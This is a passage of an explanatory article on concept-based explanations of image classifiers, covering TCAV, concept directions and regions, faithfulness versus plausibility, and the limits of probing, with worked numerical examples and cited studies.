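# Explaining image classifiers by the concepts they detect

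## What it means to explain an image classifier by the features it detects

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "zebra", "school bus" or "benign mole". Most current classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers set by an automatic training procedure. The field of explainable artificial intelligence tries to work out why such a program gave a particular answer. A concept explanation, one of the field's main tools for images, accounts for the label by naming things the network detected in the picture, such as stripes, a wheel or a red head.

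Researchers use the word "concept" loosely. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, take it to mean a notion that people can describe in ordinary language, and they compare concepts to an alphabet that users and the model share. A survey by Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, uses a broader definition that includes attributes people define in advance (a beak), clusters of similar pictures that a network forms during training, typical examples or parts of them, and phrases from a written description of a class. In all these uses, a concept is a property that a person can name or at least recognise. A feature is anything a network's internal activity responds to, whether or not anyone has a word for it. Much of the trouble with concept explanations comes from assuming that a feature is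 the same as the concept it is named after.

### From pixels to a label

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels enters the network as 150,528 numbers, three per pixel. The numbers pass through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored weights, adds up the products and applies a simple rule, such as replacing negative results with zero. A layer's outputs for one picture are called its activations. The final layer produces a raw score, called a logit, for each class, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. For example, logits of 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and −0.5 for "car" become probabilities of 69, 25 and 6 percent, and the network returns "cat", the most probable class.

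Training on many labelled pictures adjusts the model's weights so that its outputs come closer to the correct labels. It does not require the model to detect any particular feature, such as whiskers. Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) note in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* that a model can reach high accuracy without expressing its predictions through concepts its users know. Researchers have to find out after training whether the model has formed such concepts.

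Concept-based methods split the network in two at some layer. In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) write the classifier f as f(x) = g(h(x)), where the encoder h turns a picture x into activations a = h(x) and the head g turns those activations into the output. They observe that the methods they studied first extract concepts from the activations, then score how much each concept contributes to the output. Many methods look for a concept as a direction in the space of activations, as in the example of stripes and zebras.

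The researcher chooses where to cut the network. If the cut is just before the last layer, g is a single weighted sum that is easy to read, but h contains almost the entire network and remains unexplained. An earlier cut leaves less of the network unexplained but makes the path from features to label harder to follow.

### Three answers to "why this label?"

An image classifier's output, such as "cat, 69 percent", is the simplest answer to why it chose a label, but it may not explain the choice. In *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, Besold and Uckelman (2018) discuss the equivalent reply to a rejected loan applicant, that the algorithm put out a "no". They argue that this gives a reason for the refusal but usually doesn't explain it, because it gives no insight into how the result came about, much like telling a child who wants more candy "because I said so".

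A heat map goes further by colouring the pixels that mattered most. *xAI-CV* (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025) describes the main methods. The earliest computes how strongly a small change in each pixel would change the class score. Class activation mapping instead adds up a late layer's feature maps, using weights for the class. These maps are grids of activations that still correspond to places in the picture. Its successor, Grad-CAM, derives the weights from gradients, the rates at which the score changes with the activations, so it works on most convolutional networks without altering them.

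Nguyen and colleagues report that many heat-map methods produce similar maps even after the network's weights are randomised. Such maps can hardly describe what the network computed. Even an accurate map would not show which feature the network detected. If it highlights a bird's head, the network may have responded to the beak, to redness, or to a bright area. Mirhaji and colleagues add that highlights do not show whether the presence or the absence of a feature supports the label, or how several features combine. According to Fel and colleagues, a heat map shows where the network detected something, but a useful explanation must also identify what it detected.

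A list of detected concepts shows what the classifier found in an image, and a birdwatcher can agree or disagree with a list like "Bird: red head, long beak". But Lee and colleagues mention that "fluffy" and "ear" do not add up to "fluffy ear", because the fluff may belong to something else in the picture. The list also doesn't show how the features led to the label, a problem that an early and still useful paper examined.

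### The factory picture and the missing argument

In *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017) sorted AI systems by what their users can understand of them. In an opaque system, the user cannot see how inputs lead to outputs. In an interpretable system, the user can study the mathematics that turns inputs into outputs. In a regression model, for example, she can compare the weights to see which inputs count most. They thought deep networks were unlikely to be interpretable for most users. A comprehensible system produces symbols along with its output, usually words or images, and the user can relate these to both the input and the decision. Its inner workings may still be opaque. The researchers compared such a system to a doctor who tells a patient which indicators led to a diagnosis, and who would give colleagues the technical reasoning.

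Doran and colleagues illustrate comprehensibility with a picture of a factory and a list of objects found in it. Users will probably notice that these objects often appear together in factories and feel that the label makes sense, but that reasoning is their own and draws on what they know about factories. Someone with different knowledge might connect the same objects to the label differently, so Doran and colleagues consider it dangerous to leave this step to analysts. They conclude that interpretable and comprehensible models "enable explanations of decisions, but do not yield explanations themselves".

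To remedy this, they proposed a reasoning engine that would combine the symbols a comprehensible model outputs with a knowledge base of relations between concepts, and deduce how the symbols bear on the decision. The explanation would then be a complete argument. Lee and colleagues later argued similarly for using knowledge representation, the branch of AI concerned with facts and rules in logical form, in work on vision models. They point out that if a head is part of a person, then detecting a head should imply that a person is present, and that researchers can check a model against such constraints.

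An explicit argument is useful because it is easier to criticise than a hunch. But the argument may not reflect how the network classified the image, and a better knowledge base would not fix this. Suppose the network recognised the factory by its grey light. The engine would still deduce "factory" from the machinery on the list. Its argument would be valid, its premises true, and its conclusion the same as the network's output, even though the network had not relied on the machinery.

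FLUENT, a recent system described by Mirhaji and colleagues, is similar to the engine and explains pictures of bees with rules that experts wrote. One rule identifies a green metallic sweat bee by its green head and thorax, the pollen on its hind legs, and the absence of a fuzzy body or dense hair on the hind legs. FLUENT uses separate sets of predictors for the concepts and the label, estimates how often each errs, and selects the rule with the most support. The rule interprets the evidence by the standards of entomology, and Mirhaji and colleagues acknowledge that it does not reconstruct the classifier's decision process. They score the classifier's label and the label implied by the rule separately.

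### Four questions to put to any concept explanation

An invented network makes the possible faults easier to see. It sorts pictures into "bird" and "not bird", and its head appears to compute

bird logit = 2 × red head + 1 × long beak − 1.5

where each feature counts as 1 if the network detected it and 0 if not. The label is "bird" when the logit is above zero. A photograph of a woodpecker has both features, so the logit is 1.5, and the explanation reads "bird, because of the red head and the long beak".

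An explanation that lists the features a network detected deserves full belief only if it meets four conditions, any of which can fail while the other three hold. Each feature must match its name (naming), the output must depend on it (use), and the output must follow from the listed features alone (completeness). The explanation must also account for why the network detected those features in this image (origin).

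Naming fails if the feature named "red head" responds to anything red near the top of the picture, and in this picture that is a feeder hanging above a brown bird. The sum is still correct, removing the feeder lowers the logit by 2 and flips the label, and a researcher can trace the activation back to the feeder's pixels. Only the name is wrong, but it leads the reader to believe that the classifier detected a red head.

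Real detectors are prone to responding to things that tend to accompany a concept, rather than to the concept itself. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained simple detectors for 148 concepts on the activations of ResNet-50, a widely used image network. For each concept, they gathered pictures that the detector had wrongly flagged as containing it, then trained a second detector with those false alarms as its positive examples. Although their training included no real examples of their concepts, the second detectors averaged 74 percent accuracy, compared with 81 percent for the originals and 50 percent for guessing. Good accuracy can therefore come largely from accompanying things, so it is poor evidence that a detector labelled "horse" detects horses.

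An explanation can fail on use alone, even when every feature is named correctly and the output can be computed from the listed features. Suppose red heads appear in every forest picture in the collection and in no others, and the network computes 2 × forest + 1 × long beak − 1.5. The formula with "red head" in place of "forest" matches the network on every picture, and the red-head detector fires on red feathers, as it should. But if we recolour the woodpecker's head brown, the logit stays at 1.5. The formula matched the network only because red heads and forests always occur together in this collection.

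An incomplete list is harder to notice. Suppose the true formula has one more term, 3 × open water, and the picture shows a red-headed, long-beaked crane standing in a lake. The listed features are properly named, the network uses them, and we understand how it detects them. But they add up to only 1.5, while the network's logit is 4.5. Recolouring the crane's head lowers the logit by exactly 2, as expected from the formula, yet the label remains "bird" because the open water adds 3 to the logit.

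An explanation can leave out the origin of its features even when everything else is in order. The feature names may hold up across thousands of pictures, interventions may have the predicted effects, and the features' contributions may add up to the logit, but nobody can say why the encoder registered a red head in this particular photograph, because the explanation takes the features as given. This matters most when a generally reliable detector makes a mistake. If it registers a red head on a grey-headed pigeon, the formula accounts perfectly for the logit but doesn't explain the false detection.

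### Present in the network, or used by it

Researchers often test for a concept by decoding it, which means training a small classifier to recover it from a network's activations. Success shows that h preserved the information, but not that g uses it.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, decoded colour, shape and texture well above chance from the upper layers of untrained networks, which had not learned to decide anything. After the networks were trained on one of the three properties, the other two became harder to decode but stayed above chance. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026), a paper on recognising the intent of drones, states formally that a property can be recoverable from the activations even when forcing it to take one value or another does not change the distribution of the classifier's outputs.

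*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) describes a classifier trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds. When every training picture showed waterbirds on water or landbirds on land, the classifier scored only 38.4 percent on its worst combination of bird and background. The same classifier reached 94 percent when the background was replaced with plain grey, which shows that it had learned to recognize the birds well.

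"Outweighed" fits that result slightly better than "unused", because the old head could use the bird once the background was gone, and the logits were close to the sum of what bird and background gave separately. A second experiment comes closer to true disuse. Each picture had an easy half and a hard half, and in training the two always agreed. The network scored 0 percent on the worst group of pictures whose halves disagreed, yet in two of the three versions a new classifier could still decode the hard half from the network's activations with high accuracy. Kirichenko and colleagues concluded that it is practical to keep h and retrain only the last layer on balanced data, which matched or beat far more complex methods.

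The gap persists in models that answer questions about pictures in words. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, examined two small open models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, that sometimes call a red traffic light green. Using a trained probe, they estimate that the visual evidence for the right answer was present inside the model in 84.4 percent of LLaVA's errors and 70.0 percent of Qwen's, with more cautious lower bounds of 77.5 and 61.0 percent. These figures depend on the probe and on an assumption about how it errs, but one check supports them. Strengthening the model's attention to the object in question corrected errors twice as often where the probe had found evidence as where it had not.

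The claim that a network used stripes to classify an image requires different evidence from the claim that its activations contain information about stripes. Testing whether the network used stripes requires changing them and observing the output.

### Faithful or merely plausible

An explanation can also be convincing without being accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), separate plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. Their example is a text generator trained on explanations that humans wrote. It learns to produce explanations people find convincing, with no guarantee that the model worked that way. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Readers will not think to check an explanation that seems sensible,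 as the list of factory objects does.

Researchers cannot measure faithfulness directly. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers rely on indirect tests that rest on different assumptions and can disagree. The four questions divide faithfulness into parts that are easier to test.

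Besold and Uckelman argue that a practical explanation need only approximate the truth, provided it suits the purpose of the question and lets the hearer act in a more informed way. Doran and colleagues also doubt that completeness is always desirable, since a good doctor simplifies. I agree that an explanation can be incomplete, because leaving out a minor term does little harm if the reader knows that something is missing. But the features it names must still be ones the network used. Someone told "red head" when the network relied on the forest will act on the wrong feature, so the explanation fails Besold and Uckelman's own test.

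### What "follows from" can mean

Explanations tend to slide between three meanings of the claim that a label follows from some features. The bird formula separates them.

The red head contributes 2 to the woodpecker's logit and the beak contributes 1, so the logit is 2 + 1 − 1.5 = 1.5.

Causation concerns what would happen if a feature changed. Without the red head, the logit drops to −0.5 and the label flips. Without the long beak, it drops to 0.5 and the label stays the same. The beak can never change the label in this network, because the beak alone yields −0.5. "Bird, because of the long beak" is therefore true as an explanation of part of the score but false as an explanation of the label. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that such experiments can show that a component matters without showing what it does, and that other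 parts of a network may partly compensate when researchers disable it.

Logical explanations provide guarantees about the classifier's output. Given the formula, a red head ensures the label "bird" whatever the beak is like. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) defines two explanations of this kind. An abductive explanation is a smallest set of concepts that preserves the output when all the others are erased from the activations. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set whose erasure changes the output. For the woodpecker, both sets contain only the red head. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (Hoarau, 2026) offers heat maps with a comparable guarantee: the highlighted concepts ensure the prediction, and no smaller selection of them would.

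Twenty concepts can be present or absent in more than a million combinations. To avoid checking them all, Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never turns the model away from its original answer, which reduces the checking to a single run. They support this assumption with experiments, but acknowledge that erasing one concept can disturb others. These guarantees therefore depend on how well the method erases a concept without changing the rest.

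It also matters whether the logic describes the world or the network. Poeta and colleagues illustrate a concept explanation with the rule "beak → parrot". This rule is false of animals, since sparrows also have beaks, but it could be true of a network's outputs on some set of pictures. A reasoning engine of the kind Doran and colleagues proposed draws on rules about the world, whereas a user who wants to know why the network returned "parrot" needs rules about the network's outputs.

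### The cases

The nine cases apply these distinctions, and each tests a different part of the claim "the model decided this because it saw that". The first, on stripes and zebras, covers the basic test of whether a trained network uses a concept that a person has named. In the work on faces, researchers change the concept itself to see whether the decision changes. For everyday objects, and then for scenes and aircraft, they extract features from the network first and name them afterwards, which makes it harder to be sure that the names are right and the set of features is complete. Cars and school buses raise the question of the origin of concepts. The bird classifiers, known as concept bottleneck models, are built to predict annotated concepts and decide from those, so they ought to be the easiest to explain. But random concepts can classify as well as meaningful ones, so accuracy cannot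 show that the concepts explain the decision. In the driving case, the rules are right but the detected concepts are wrong. Skin lesions come last because doctors and patients see the explanation and have to decide what to believe.

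## Stripes and zebras: testing a trained network for a named concept

With Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a user can test whether a trained network recognises zebras by their stripes, without retraining it. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, and much of the later work on concept explanations builds on it. The user defines the concept by supplying pictures of it, so it need not be one of the labels the network learned. The resulting score, between 0 and 1, is the share of zebra pictures for which moving the activations slightly towards "striped" would raise the zebra logit.

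### From pictures to a direction

The user first collects photographs of striped things and a second set of random photographs. A few photographs can be enough. Using 30 pictures per concept from an image search, Kim and colleagues found that arms mattered more to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried. This agrees with earlier work in which a network's representation of a dumbbell included an arm holding it.

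The network, cut at some layer into an encoder h and a head g, turns each photograph x into activations a = h(x). A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets. It looks for a vector v and a number b such that

v · a + b > 0

holds for the striped photographs and fails for the random ones. The dot product v · a multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results. The points where the left side equals zero form a flat boundary, and v stands at right angles to it, pointing to the striped side. Scaled to length 1, v is the concept direction for stripes at that layer.

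Real layers have thousands of activations, but this example uses two. Suppose the striped photographs cluster around the point (4, 5) and the random ones around (1, 1), in round clouds of equal spread. The best boundary is perpendicular to the line between the two centres and crosses it at the midpoint. The centres differ by (3, 4), and dividing this by its length, 5, gives the concept direction v = (0.6, 0.8).

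### From a direction to a score

TCAV now turns to the zebra pictures and to the head g. For each picture, it computes how fast the zebra logit rises as the activations move along v:

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [g(h(x) + εv) − g(h(x))] / ε = ∇g(h(x)) · v

Here g stands for the zebra logit alone, and the gradient ∇g lists how fast that logit changes with each activation. The gradient differs from picture to picture, because the rules in the later layers, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, switch parts of the network on and off. Four zebra photographs might give these values:

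| Photograph | Gradient | Sensitivity S to stripes |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0 |
| B | (1, 0) | 0.6 |
| C | (0, 1) | 0.8 |
| D | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 |

Moving photograph A's activations by 0.1 along v would raise its zebra logit by about 0.2. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures with a positive sensitivity:

TCAV = (number of zebra pictures with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra pictures)

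In the example, the score is 3/4, or 0.75. A score near 1 means a push towards stripes raises the zebra logit in nearly every zebra picture, and a score near 0 means it almost never does. Meaningless directions tend to score about 0.5. If the user splits the network just before a linear last layer, the gradient is the same for every picture, so a single run can only return 0 or 1.

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two widely used networks, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. As expected, the scores showed that red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. They also linked "female" to the class "apron", although the networks' training labels did not include gender. Many experiments used a relative version of the method, in which the classifier separates striped pictures from dotted and meshed ones instead of random ones. The resulting direction captures what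 distinguishes stripes from other textures, rather than texture in general.

### Ruling out chance

Any two sets of pictures yield a direction, even if both are random, and that direction can score high by chance. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random photographs, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the average score of directions learned from sets of random images as the baseline.

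The test caught an error in one layer of GoogLeNet, where dots received a high score for zebras. It rejected the directions from that layer, and among the directions that passed, stripes were always the most important texture.

Passing the test makes it unlikely that the score is an accident of which random photographs the user drew, but it doesn't establish that the direction stands for stripes. If most of the striped examples were also black and white, a direction for "black and white" would pass just as reliably. A significant result can also reflect a small effect. When scores vary by about 0.1 between independent runs, the average of 500 runs is uncertain by only about 0.004, so even an average of 0.52 counts as significant.

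### Captions with a known answer

To check TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues built a training set of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a one-word caption printed in each picture. A network could learn to recognise the cab, the word "cab", or both. They trained four networks that differed in how reliable the captions were. At a noise level of 0 the caption always matched the picture, and at 0.3 a random word such as "rabbit" replaced it 30 percent of the time. They then tested each network on pictures without captions, where accuracy would stay high if the network had relied on the image and fall if it had relied on the caption.

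The TCAV test used one direction learned from ordinary pictures of each class and another learned from captions surrounded by shuffled pixels. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the image than on the caption in the caption-free test, and the image's TCAV score was high too. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose with the noise level, and so did the image's TCAV score. The agreement at zero noise is the most informative because the caption always matched the image in that network's training data. That data could not separate the two, but the example pictures given to TCAV did.

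This is good evidence that the method works under favourable conditions. The two concepts occupy different parts of the picture, and the researchers could produce either one without the other. Stripes are harder to separate from a zebra.

Kim and colleagues also recruited 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge from heat maps what the networks had relied on. Each person worked on one network, trained with either perfect or entirely random captions, and completed six tasks covering the three classes and two kinds of heat map. In each task, they saw four pictures with their maps and rated the importance of the image and the caption on ten-point scales. They correctly identified the more important one 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They were about as likely to be "very confident" when they were wrong as when they were right. For the cab class in the network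 trained with perfect captions, they rated the caption as more important, although the network had relied more on the image.

The experiment shows that these heat maps misled people about a simple question. Participants never saw TCAV scores, so the experiment did not test how well they would have understood a table of concept scores.

### Grading diabetic eye disease

The first medical test was on a network that grades photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a treatable eye disease that can cause blindness. Grades run from 0 for no disease to 4 for the most advanced form. Doctors base the grade on indicators such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels (microaneurysms) and scars from laser treatment. Kim and colleagues found high TCAV scores for the indicators relevant to grade 4 and a low score for an irrelevant one.

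The results for grade 1 were less reassuring, because a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2 also scored fairly high, and the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor advising the team said she would like to tell the network to give that aneurysm less weight in grade 1.

The finding is consistent with the error but doesn't fully explain it. A high score for grade 1 means that the aneurysms raise the grade 1 logit, which on its own favours the correct answer. To account for the answer "2", they would have to raise the grade 2 logit by more, and TCAV only counts how often a logit rises, not by how much. The researchers also did not remove the aneurysms from the photographs to see whether the grade changed, so the doctor was left with a good suspicion to follow up.

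### From "sensitive to stripes" to "because of stripes"

Suppose a network adds 3 × min(s, 1) to the zebra logit, where s is the strength of the stripes it detects. In a clear photograph of a zebra, s = 2. More stripes would not raise the logit, so the sensitivity is zero and TCAV doesn't count the picture. Yet removing the stripes would lower the logit by 3. In a photograph of a muddy zebra, s = 0.1. The sensitivity is 3, but the faint stripes contribute only 0.3 to the logit. TCAV measures the effect of adding slightly more of a concept, whereas the claim that the network classified a picture as a zebra because of its stripes is about the stripes already there.

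*Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) mentions a later variant that fixes this fault. The variant accumulates gradients along the path from a baseline to the picture's activations, instead of using the gradient at one point. For the clear photograph, accumulating them from s = 0 to s = 2 gives the full contribution of 3.

Sensitivity also differs from detection. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) describes TCAV's linear classifier as a detector that detects stripes when v · a + b is positive. The sensitivity formula uses v but not b, so the score could be 1 for a class even if the classifier detects stripes in none of its pictures.

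A class-wide score may also not hold for an individual picture. Kim and colleagues produced random noise that a network labelled "zebra", but the noise had a different distribution of TCAV scores from pictures of real zebras. TCAV gives some evidence that a network uses a concept, but almost none that the tested concepts fully explain a prediction, because their scores don't add up to it. If stripes score 0.9 and grass 0.8, we still don't know how much either contributes to the logit, or whether a third concept contributes more than both.

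The evidence that the network uses stripes is indirect, because the test doesn't change the stripes in the photograph. Adding a multiple of v to the activations may even produce a combination that no photograph would cause. Researchers working on faces tested more directly, by changing the concept in the picture.

### What a count of signs leaves out

The standard score ignores the magnitude of the gradients. If all four gradients in the zebra example were a thousand times smaller, the score would still be 0.75. A concept that raises the logit very slightly in every picture therefore scores 1, higher than the 0.5 for a concept that raises it a lot in half of them. Kim and colleagues noted that a different measure could take magnitude into account.

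Counting signs also makes the score unstable. Suppose a new batch of random photographs turns the direction by 16 degrees, from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6). The sensitivities of photographs A, B and C become 2.2, 0.8 and 0.6, so they all stay positive. Photograph D's sensitivity is close to zero, but its change from −0.1 to +0.1 raises the TCAV score from 0.75 to 1.

Using more random photographs makes the direction more stable. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, prove under mild conditions that its variance shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, so ten times as many examples leave a tenth of the variance. Their experiments with N between 10 and 300 confirm this on networks for images, text and tables. The variance of the TCAV score, however, often fell at first and then levelled off. They attribute this largely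 to borderline pictures like photograph D. If a picture's sensitivity would be exactly zero along the ideal direction, even a tiny error in the estimated direction decides its sign.

Wenkmann and Garreau warn that a user may get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another and draw contradictory conclusions. For a stable score, they recommend dividing the available random photographs among several runs and averaging the results, since the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs. A user who needs the direction itself, for example to steer a network away from a bias, does better with one large set. Averaging corrects only for chance variation, so if the direction consistently represents the wrong thing, the score will be stable but wrong.

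### Directions that carry other concepts

A concept direction reflects whatever its example pictures have in common. Kim and colleagues learned a direction from pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three closest matches were pinstripes, presumably because the executives wore suits and ties. They recommend this kind of sorting as a check on the example pictures, and it takes little effort.

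Nicolson and colleagues studied the problem with Elements, a dataset of artificial pictures of shapes with different colours and textures, in which they could control which concepts appeared together. They trained one network on pictures in which all combinations were equally common, and another on pictures in which only triangles could be red. Both had to recognise striped triangles. In the first network, only stripes and triangles had high TCAV scores across several layers. In the second, red also scored high, because the directions for "red" and "triangle" were closer together than in the first.

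They consider it unlikely that the second network used red, since it correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in its test set, including those of other colours. Perfect accuracy doesn't rule this out, because if red always implies a triangle, a network can let red raise the logit a little without making a mistake. Showing it a red striped square would be a better test. The TCAV score alone doesn't show whether a network uses red or whether red merely lies close to something it uses.

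A concept's direction can also reflect the concepts it excludes. In the same networks, the direction for "red" pointed partly away from those for "blue" and "green", so it stood for "red, and neither blue nor green". A direction can encode position too. When all the examples had their stripes on the left, the result was a direction for stripes on the left. Nicolson and colleagues used such directions to show that the network's response to stripes depended on where they were. For a class defined as striped triangles on the left, the direction for stripes on the left scored high, while the one for stripes on the right often did no better than chance.

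### Other layers, other examples

TCAV scores a concept at one layer, and the score may differ at another. In a network trained on Elements, crosses appeared to count towards the class "solid red squares" at one layer and against it at the next. The shape detectors were more than 93 percent accurate at every layer, so poor detection cannot explain the contradiction. In ResNet-50, stripes seemed to count towards "tiger" and "leopard" at a late layer but to have no effect at earlier ones, although the stripe detector was more than 96 percent accurate throughout.

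Such conflicts occur in a minority of cases, but they are not rare. Nicolson and colleagues found that for 14 percent of the combinations of class and concept they tested in ResNet-50, and 23 percent in Elements, at least a quarter of the layers had scores on the opposite side of the chance baseline from the rest. They also proved that two directions at different layers can have the same effect on every picture only in the special case where the computation between the layers is linear, apart from a component that repeats exactly with each step along the first direction. They suspect that the directions capture different aspects of a concept, and advise users to test several layers. If the layers' scores conflict, there is no single answer to whether the network is sensitive to stripes.

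The choice of examples can matter even more. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) learned two sets of directions for 32 concepts in one scene classifier, each from a different collection of labelled photographs, ADE20k or Pascal. They compared the two directions for each concept by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was about 0.08, with 0.27 for "ceiling", 0.01 for "bag" and slightly below zero for "rock". Yet each set of directions detected its concepts well in the collection it was learned from.

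Two directions at nearly right angles can both detect ceilings well, because many different clues may indicate a ceiling, but they cannot both be the network's only representation of one. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from what the collections contain. For example, dogs appear in 12 percent of the Pascal pictures and 0.5 percent of those in ADE20k. They recommend using examples that resemble the network's training data, but concede that few suitable collections exist.

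The choice of comparison examples also affects how accurately a direction detects its concept. For a network that recognises melanoma, Nicolson and colleagues learned directions for medical concepts such as irregular streaks. With random skin pictures as the comparison set, the detectors were 50 to 65 percent accurate, where guessing would give 50 percent. With pictures that experts had marked as lacking the concept, accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 percent. Detectors for rulers and dark corners, which have no medical meaning, reached 80 to 90 percent. There is little reason to call a direction "irregular streaks" if it barely separates pictures of streaks from the comparison pictures, even if its TCAV score is high.

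Ramaswamy and colleagues raise a related doubt about whether networks detect the concepts used in explanations. They trained linear concept detectors on a network's activations and compared them with the scene classifier, using a measure of precision that adjusts for how common each concept is. The median was 7.6 percent for concepts and 37.5 percent for scenes. One method explained "bathroom" (43.3 percent) by toilet (39.9), shower (18.8), countertop (12.6), bathtub (11.1) and screen door (9.6). They argue that a network that recognises bathrooms better than toilets probably did not identify the bathroom from the toilet, and that explanations should use only concepts that are easy to learn.

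That rule seems slightly too strict, because several unreliable clues can together support a reliable decision. A network could confidently classify an image as a bathroom by combining faint evidence of a toilet, a shower and a bathtub. But an explanation that singled out the toilet would still mislead, because the network would have responded to the combination.

### Better ways to compute the direction

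Some of these problems arise because a linear classifier learns the direction that best separates two sets of pictures. That direction can differ sharply from the one TCAV requires, which is the direction in which the activations move when a picture gains stripes.

Suppose the first activation equals stripes plus brightness, and the second equals brightness alone. A classifier can recover the stripes perfectly by subtracting the second from the first, so its direction is (1, −1), or (0.71, −0.71) at length 1. But adding stripes to a picture moves the activations along (1, 0). If the zebra logit is the first activation plus twice the second, adding stripes raises the logit in every picture, yet the sensitivity along the classifier's direction is 0.71 − 1.42 = −0.71. TCAV would return 0 when the correct score is 1, even though the classifier detects stripes perfectly.

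Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues demonstrate the fault on simulated activations in *Navigating Neural Space* (2022). When they multiplied the concept's signal by a thousand, the classifier's direction moved away from the true one, because a small weight is enough when the signal is large. Their alternative, the pattern-based direction, best follows the strength of the concept, even if another direction separates the examples better.

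A simpler option is to subtract the average activations of the random pictures from those of the striped pictures. If both sets are equally bright on average, this gives the correct (1, 0) in the example. It is also fast, and Wenkmann and Garreau found that it gave the most stable directions for a given amount of computing. But if the striped examples are brighter by 0.5 on average, the difference is (1.5, 0.5), which again includes brightness, so this method still depends on well-chosen examples.

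### Regions instead of directions

A concept may have no single direction. Crabbé and van der Schaar illustrate this with tigers, zebras, lions and cows. If tigers are at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1), a straight line can separate each animal from the other three, so a linear last layer can classify all four. But no straight line separates the two striped animals from the two plain ones. The network was trained only to tell the animals apart, which doesn't require such a line.

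Their concept activation regions allow the striped pictures to form several clusters. A function called a kernel turns distance into closeness, and the concept density at a point is its average closeness to the striped examples minus its average closeness to the plain ones. With the kernel exp(−distance²), a new picture at (0.9, 0.8), near the tigers, has an average closeness of 0.48 to the striped animals and 0.03 to the plain ones. Its density is about 0.44, which is positive, so the picture is classified as striped. In practice, a support vector classifier draws the region more efficiently, because it keeps only the examples that matter for the boundary.

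Crabbé and van der Schaar compared regions with directions on handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and 112 bird attributes. The regions detected the concepts more accurately, especially in the later layers. Higher accuracy is more reason to label a detector with the concept, but the earlier experiment with false alarms showed that accuracy alone is weak evidence that the label is right.

The new score, TCAR, is the share of a class's examples whose activations fall inside the concept's region. Crabbé and van der Schaar compared it with the share of examples in which people had marked the concept. The correlation was 1.00 for digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds, compared with 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for TCAV. They conclude that TCAR reflects the association between classes and concepts more faithfully than TCAV.

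The comparison favours TCAR by design, because TCAR measures how many zebra pictures register as striped, which should track how many zebras have stripes. TCAR doesn't involve the zebra logit, so a network that encoded stripes perfectly but didn't use them to classify zebras would get the same score as one that relied on them entirely. TCAV's link between American crows and yellow wings does look wrong, but TCAR can't show how the head g uses wing colour, because it leaves g out.

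### ConEx and automatic examples

Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, address the choice of examples by automating it. A language model lists visible attributes for each class, such as "floppy ears" for a golden retriever. A second model finds and outlines each attribute in the pictures. ConEx drops attributes that appear in fewer than 15 percent of a class's pictures or that fail a test of how well they cover the object, which left 3,602 concepts for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. (Other methods look for directions without starting from words, as the work on everyday objects does.)

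The outlines help keep the background out of the direction. ConEx feeds only the outlined segments through the network. It then computes the direction by subtracting the average activations of 100 segments showing other concepts from those of 100 segments showing the concept. Directions learned this way had an average cosine similarity of 0.68 with new segments of the same concept, compared with 0.59 for directions learned from whole pictures. But the same model outlined both the training and the test segments, so this check would not reveal whether it regularly mistook, for example, a collar for floppy ears.

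ConEx also replaces the count of signs with a measure of size. It blanks out the region where it located concept k and computes

w = [p(x) − p(x without k)] / p(x)

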